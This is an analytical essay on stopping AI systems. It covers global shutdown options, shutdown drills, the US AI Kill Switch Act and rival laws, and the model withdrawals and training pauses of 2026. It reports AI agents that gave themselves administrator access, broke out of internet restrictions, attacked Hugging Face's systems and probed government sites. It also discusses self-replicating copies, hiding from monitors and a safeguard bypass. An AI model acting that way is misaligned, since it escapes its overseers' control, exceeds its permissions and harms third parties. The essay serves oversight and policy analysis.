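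Developers now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model is released. Given these results, the changes look premature, at least for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

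### Shutting down more than the machine

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, a government might consider measures that would also harm everybody else. Vermeer examined three such measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can be sure how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, so a data centre might suffer less damage than the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions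 for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to the targets would probably be better if their locations are known.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer says could be done in three ways:

- The biggest network companies could withdraw the routes that direct traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
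- The operators of the 13 root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and about 600 cables, too many to disconnect them all. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

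Any of these would do great harm to hospitals, banks and public services, and would at best stop the system from spreading and coordinating. A self-contained copy like those in Palisade's experiment would keep running on its machine, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Nguyen's guaranteed kill switch is therefore impractical and could fail to stop the system.

The last option is to release other programs against the rogue system. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others would search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

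He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. His study deliberately leaves out local measures and those that need long negotiation, so it does not show that the situation would be hopeless. He thinks countries that had planned together could respond with many quick local shutdowns, which would do less damage than one global measure.

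### What a shutdown drill would have to show

A company could easily stage a drill in which an engineer gives an order and a row of servers goes dark. That would demonstrate very little about the copies and effects that the engineer doesn't know about. Gulf News proposes a better standard, under which a company has to prove what it can stop, identify what may continue and show how it will correct mistakes. A drill that met this standard would include several awkward tests:

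- Testers cut the power at one data centre and check that no copy of the model starts elsewhere.
- They secretly start a little-used checkpoint before the drill and see whether staff find it.
- They give the agent's harness a valid account with another model provider, then check that it cannot connect after the stop.
- Before the stop, the agent sends a test payment, schedules a job for the following week and creates a spare administrator account. Staff have to find all three and undo what they can.
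- An outside organisation sees only the agent's traffic and has to work out whose agent it is.

The last test matters because Hugging Face did not know in July whose agents had attacked it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the source was also a key need. The NCSC suggests that organisations add identifying information to their agents' outgoing messages, which would help as long as the agents could not remove it.

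Planted items also let testers estimate what staff have missed. Suppose testers hide 20 items, a mix of copies, accounts and scheduled jobs, and staff find 18 of them along with 45 real ones that nobody had listed. If the real items are as hard to find as the planted ones, staff have found about 90% of the real ones and missed about five. Finding all 20 planted items would be reassuring but not conclusive, since it could easily happen even if staff were missing one item in ten.

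Testers should measure the result independently, for example by checking the chips' power use and network traffic, because the operator's dashboard may show only the jobs it tracks. They should also keep checking for some weeks, because OpenAI's last checkpoint turned up six days after the others were reported shut down. If the company has published any weights, its account of the drill should list those models as ones it cannot shut down.

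## Who may press the switch, and would they?

An AI company can switch off its own systems whenever it chooses. No US federal law requires it to keep that ability, and no law written for AI gives an official the power to order a stop. Several members of Congress proposed bills to change this in 2026. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July. The power to order a stop is useful only if it covers the systems that go wrong and the people who hold it are willing to use it, and there is reason to doubt both.

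### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) covers an AI system if the computing power needed to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

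If each model has to meet the revenue test separately, the developer of a model that went on sale in June 2026 would not need to be able to shut it down until 2027 at the earliest, because the model earned nothing in 2025. The secretary of homeland security could correct this, because the bill directs the secretary to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

Covered companies would have to be able to:

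- stop the system from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds gentler measures to this list, such as reducing the system's computing power or disabling one of its capabilities. But the bill only obliges the secretary to consider requiring those, along with the ability to move services to a backup or an earlier version. If the secretary decided against them, a company's switch might have no setting between suspending some accounts and stopping everything, and people would be slower to use it.

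A government order would work in four stages:

1. The company reports a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.
2. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
3. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which may be a full shutdown. The company carries out the order itself, and the department gets no control over its servers.
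4. The company preserves the weights and activity records, warns users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks, for example by inspecting the site.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company could be offline for a week before it had an answer. It may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. These terms are harsh, but an order that lapsed on appeal would be useless against a system that was doing harm at the time. Strangely, the bill has no rules for when a system may be restarted.

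A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The higher fine would total $7.3 billion over a year, so a company that earned more than that from a system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The attorney general can also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the stronger threat.

The bill does less to ensure that the switch works. It requires no drills, and the shutdown standards that the department must publish are voluntary. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time.

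### Would the bill have applied in July?

The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. This may explain why the bill fits that incident so poorly, though Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as a direct response to recent incidents, including this one. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill.

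To order a stop, the secretary must find that one of four things has happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- a system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- unintended conduct by a system killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

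OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators of the company's package store and used it to reach the internet. This fits the last description well, but the agents were taking a test at the time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem but doesn't resolve it.

OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which did not include Hugging Face's production machines. That would be fair, but a court might disagree because the bill does not define "other structured testing". The government's case is much weaker for the period before the agents left OpenAI's network, when a stop could have prevented the attack.

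It is also unclear whether the bill covers the research models behind most of the attack, since OpenAI was not selling them. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the bill puts that condition in its definition of a covered company, so it could be read to require a company with a qualifying product to be able to stop its internal models too.

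Even on the broadest reading, an order would have come too late. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents a week later. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, and it had shut the models down by then. The secretary could sometimes act before a disaster, because hiding from a monitor is enough to justify an order, but only in response to something that had already happened. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

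The bill's power to demand documents might have been more useful. In a letter to OpenAI on 2 September, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs. It also had not told him how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had informed any government agency. OpenAI could leave his questions unanswered, but it would have had to answer a subpoena.

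Lieu and Moran could close most of the gap by limiting the exemption to tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment and by stating that the duty to maintain a switch covers unreleased models.

### Rival bills and existing law

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to decide when to stop. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, and he told FOX 13 Seattle that no government should be in charge of it (*Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, 2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, but that required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

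According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would extend to search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay. Paul's objection is weaker against Lieu and Moran's bill, because its thresholds exclude most medical software. However, a hospital's software may still depend on a model that the bill covers.

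President Trump opposes regulation more broadly. On 14 September he dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He did not name the kill-switch bills. Some politicians who also oppose a slowdown support a switch, including Lieu and the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

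In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It may have a better chance in the next Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). House Democrats have also elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

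California nearly adopted a similar rule two years earlier. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping a model's training. It would therefore have covered unreleased models more clearly than Lieu and Moran's bill does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

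Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The person overseeing one must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. It lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release, so Article 93 probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's research models either.

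| Law or bill | Who could decide on a stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the secretary of homeland security after an incident | In a House committee at the last report |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Fast-track attempt failed in the Senate; House version introduced on 24 September |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, over an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |
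| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Law, but its duties do not yet apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | In force, with fines available since August |

### "The Law of Stop"

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal problem look like an engineering one. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully set out how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

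He thinks a law about stopping has to settle what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. An escalator is the easy case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is usually safe. A chemical plant is harder because workers must shut it down in the right order. On a railway, stopping one train affects others. With AI agents, several companies may each control a part, a stop in one place may leave the activity running in another, and the system may work around the stop.

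People can fail to use even an escalator's stop button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, although nobody needed permission to press the button. He died ten days later. Passers-by often assume that someone else will act, so the case is a poor guide to how a trained employee would behave, but it does suggest that one named person should be responsible for the decision to halt an AI system.

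Perez also examined reports of about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified them under rules he had set beforehand. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents.

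The 80% probably overstates how rarely people intervene, since an incident that someone stops early is less likely to be reported. The split between legal and technical causes is more useful because it suggests that a law like Lieu and Moran's would do little about agents unless companies also built switches that worked on them.

Perez would require a working stop at each place where people can halt an agentic system, including the infrastructure it runs on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to decide. He also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI, because some stops will fail. This approach fits the July incident better than a duty on the model's developer alone, since Hugging Face ended the incident, not OpenAI.

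### An international halt

A national law cannot stop a model that another country is building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has therefore proposed an international off-switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, argues that countries should build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners are doing with them. MIRI wants a halt to follow, but countries could build the off-switch before agreeing on whether to use it.

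This proposal is meant to act earlier than an emergency stop, by keeping anyone from building a system that no switch could control. Guthrie objects that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Verification is supposed to address this, since neither country would have to take the other's word. But both would have to admit inspectors or accept some other check, and there is little sign that they would. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

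### Who pays for a stop

Stopping a widely used model harms people who have done nothing wrong. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says a shutdown could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but the concern is reasonable.

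If a hospital's model for checking prescriptions were shut off, pharmacists would have to take over at once, and patients could suffer if there were too few pharmacists. The Kill Switch Act makes the secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the action ordered in an incident only has to be proportionate to its "nature and immediacy". The bill should also require the secretary to weigh the harm from stopping a system before giving an order.

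A company that halts its model loses revenue and perhaps customers. Vermeer doubted that a company would accept that loss unless it was liable for carrying on. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a stop would cost the company $50 million and its customers $150 million. Carrying on might lead to a disaster that does $10 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay 5%, or $500 million.

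A stop would cost everyone combined $200 million and a disaster would cost them $10 billion, so stopping is worthwhile for them if the chance of disaster is above 2%. The company itself would lose $50 million from a stop and $500 million from a disaster, so it does better to carry on until the chance reaches 10%. At a 5% chance, carrying on has an expected cost of $500 million for everyone but only $25 million for the company.

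Making the company pay for the whole disaster would lower its threshold to 0.5%. It would then stop too readily, unless it also had to compensate the customers it cut off. The text of the Kill Switch Act does not make developers legally responsible for harms their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle reports that it would. The Act's fines punish disobedience and failure to maintain a switch, so they give a company no new reason to stop before the government tells it to.

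### Misuse of the power

Officials do not lose revenue when they shut down a model, so they may be quicker to act than the company. They may also act for bad reasons, such as punishing a company that has criticised the government or helping its rival. The bill offers some protection by requiring the secretary to consult two other officials and report to Congress, and by allowing a court to review the order.

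But the grounds for an order are broad. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for a loss of control, and AI systems often pursue something other than what their operators meant, if only because they misread a request. The secretary also decides whether an incident has occurred and then rules on the company's first appeal. A higher threshold for a full shutdown than for a temporary restriction would leave less room for abuse.

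Kennedy's approach avoids this danger by relying entirely on companies. Lieu and Moran's bill lets either the company or the government order a stop. If each would independently order a necessary stop half the time, at least one of them would act in 75% of cases. In practice they are not independent, because the government will often know only what the company has told it. Letting either one order a stop also makes needless stops more likely.

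Leaving the law as it is would not prevent abuse either, because the US government has already forced a company to withdraw its models without a statute written for that purpose.

### The stops of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to certain organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

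The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the model's safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

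Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. Access returned in stages from late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after about 18 days offline. During the shutdown, Americans lost access to Fable 5 even though the order was aimed at foreigners, and the organisations using Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers did. The financial cost is unclear.

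In June, OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, though under protest. It released the model on 9 July. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face that month, but the attack came from an internal test, so delaying the public release longer would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's own pauses in training followed failures. Fortune reported that in August the company paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India reported instead that the pause came after an agent got past restrictions on internet access during training.

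| Stop | Who wanted it | What stopped | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The US government | Two models already in use | Before any demonstrated harm |
| GPT-5.6, June to July | The US government | A public release | Before |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | Some training | After the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | After agents had broken limits again |

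The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to halt or pause development if it got ahead of their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this claim, since training delays are expensive for a company racing its competitors. But the pauses came late. In June, OpenAI staff had let a suspicious run continue after an alert.

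Customers also kept the products they were already paying for during the pauses, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withdraw its main product over an alarm that might be false. The only product withdrawal in the table happened because a government insisted, and the company objected.

Four cases are too few to show that companies stop only after harm. A company that cancelled a risky experiment early might never announce it. Preventive stops are also harder to defend, because a successful one leaves no disaster to point to. Anthropic could say that nobody had shown any harm from Fable 5, but that would also have been true if the suspension had prevented harm.
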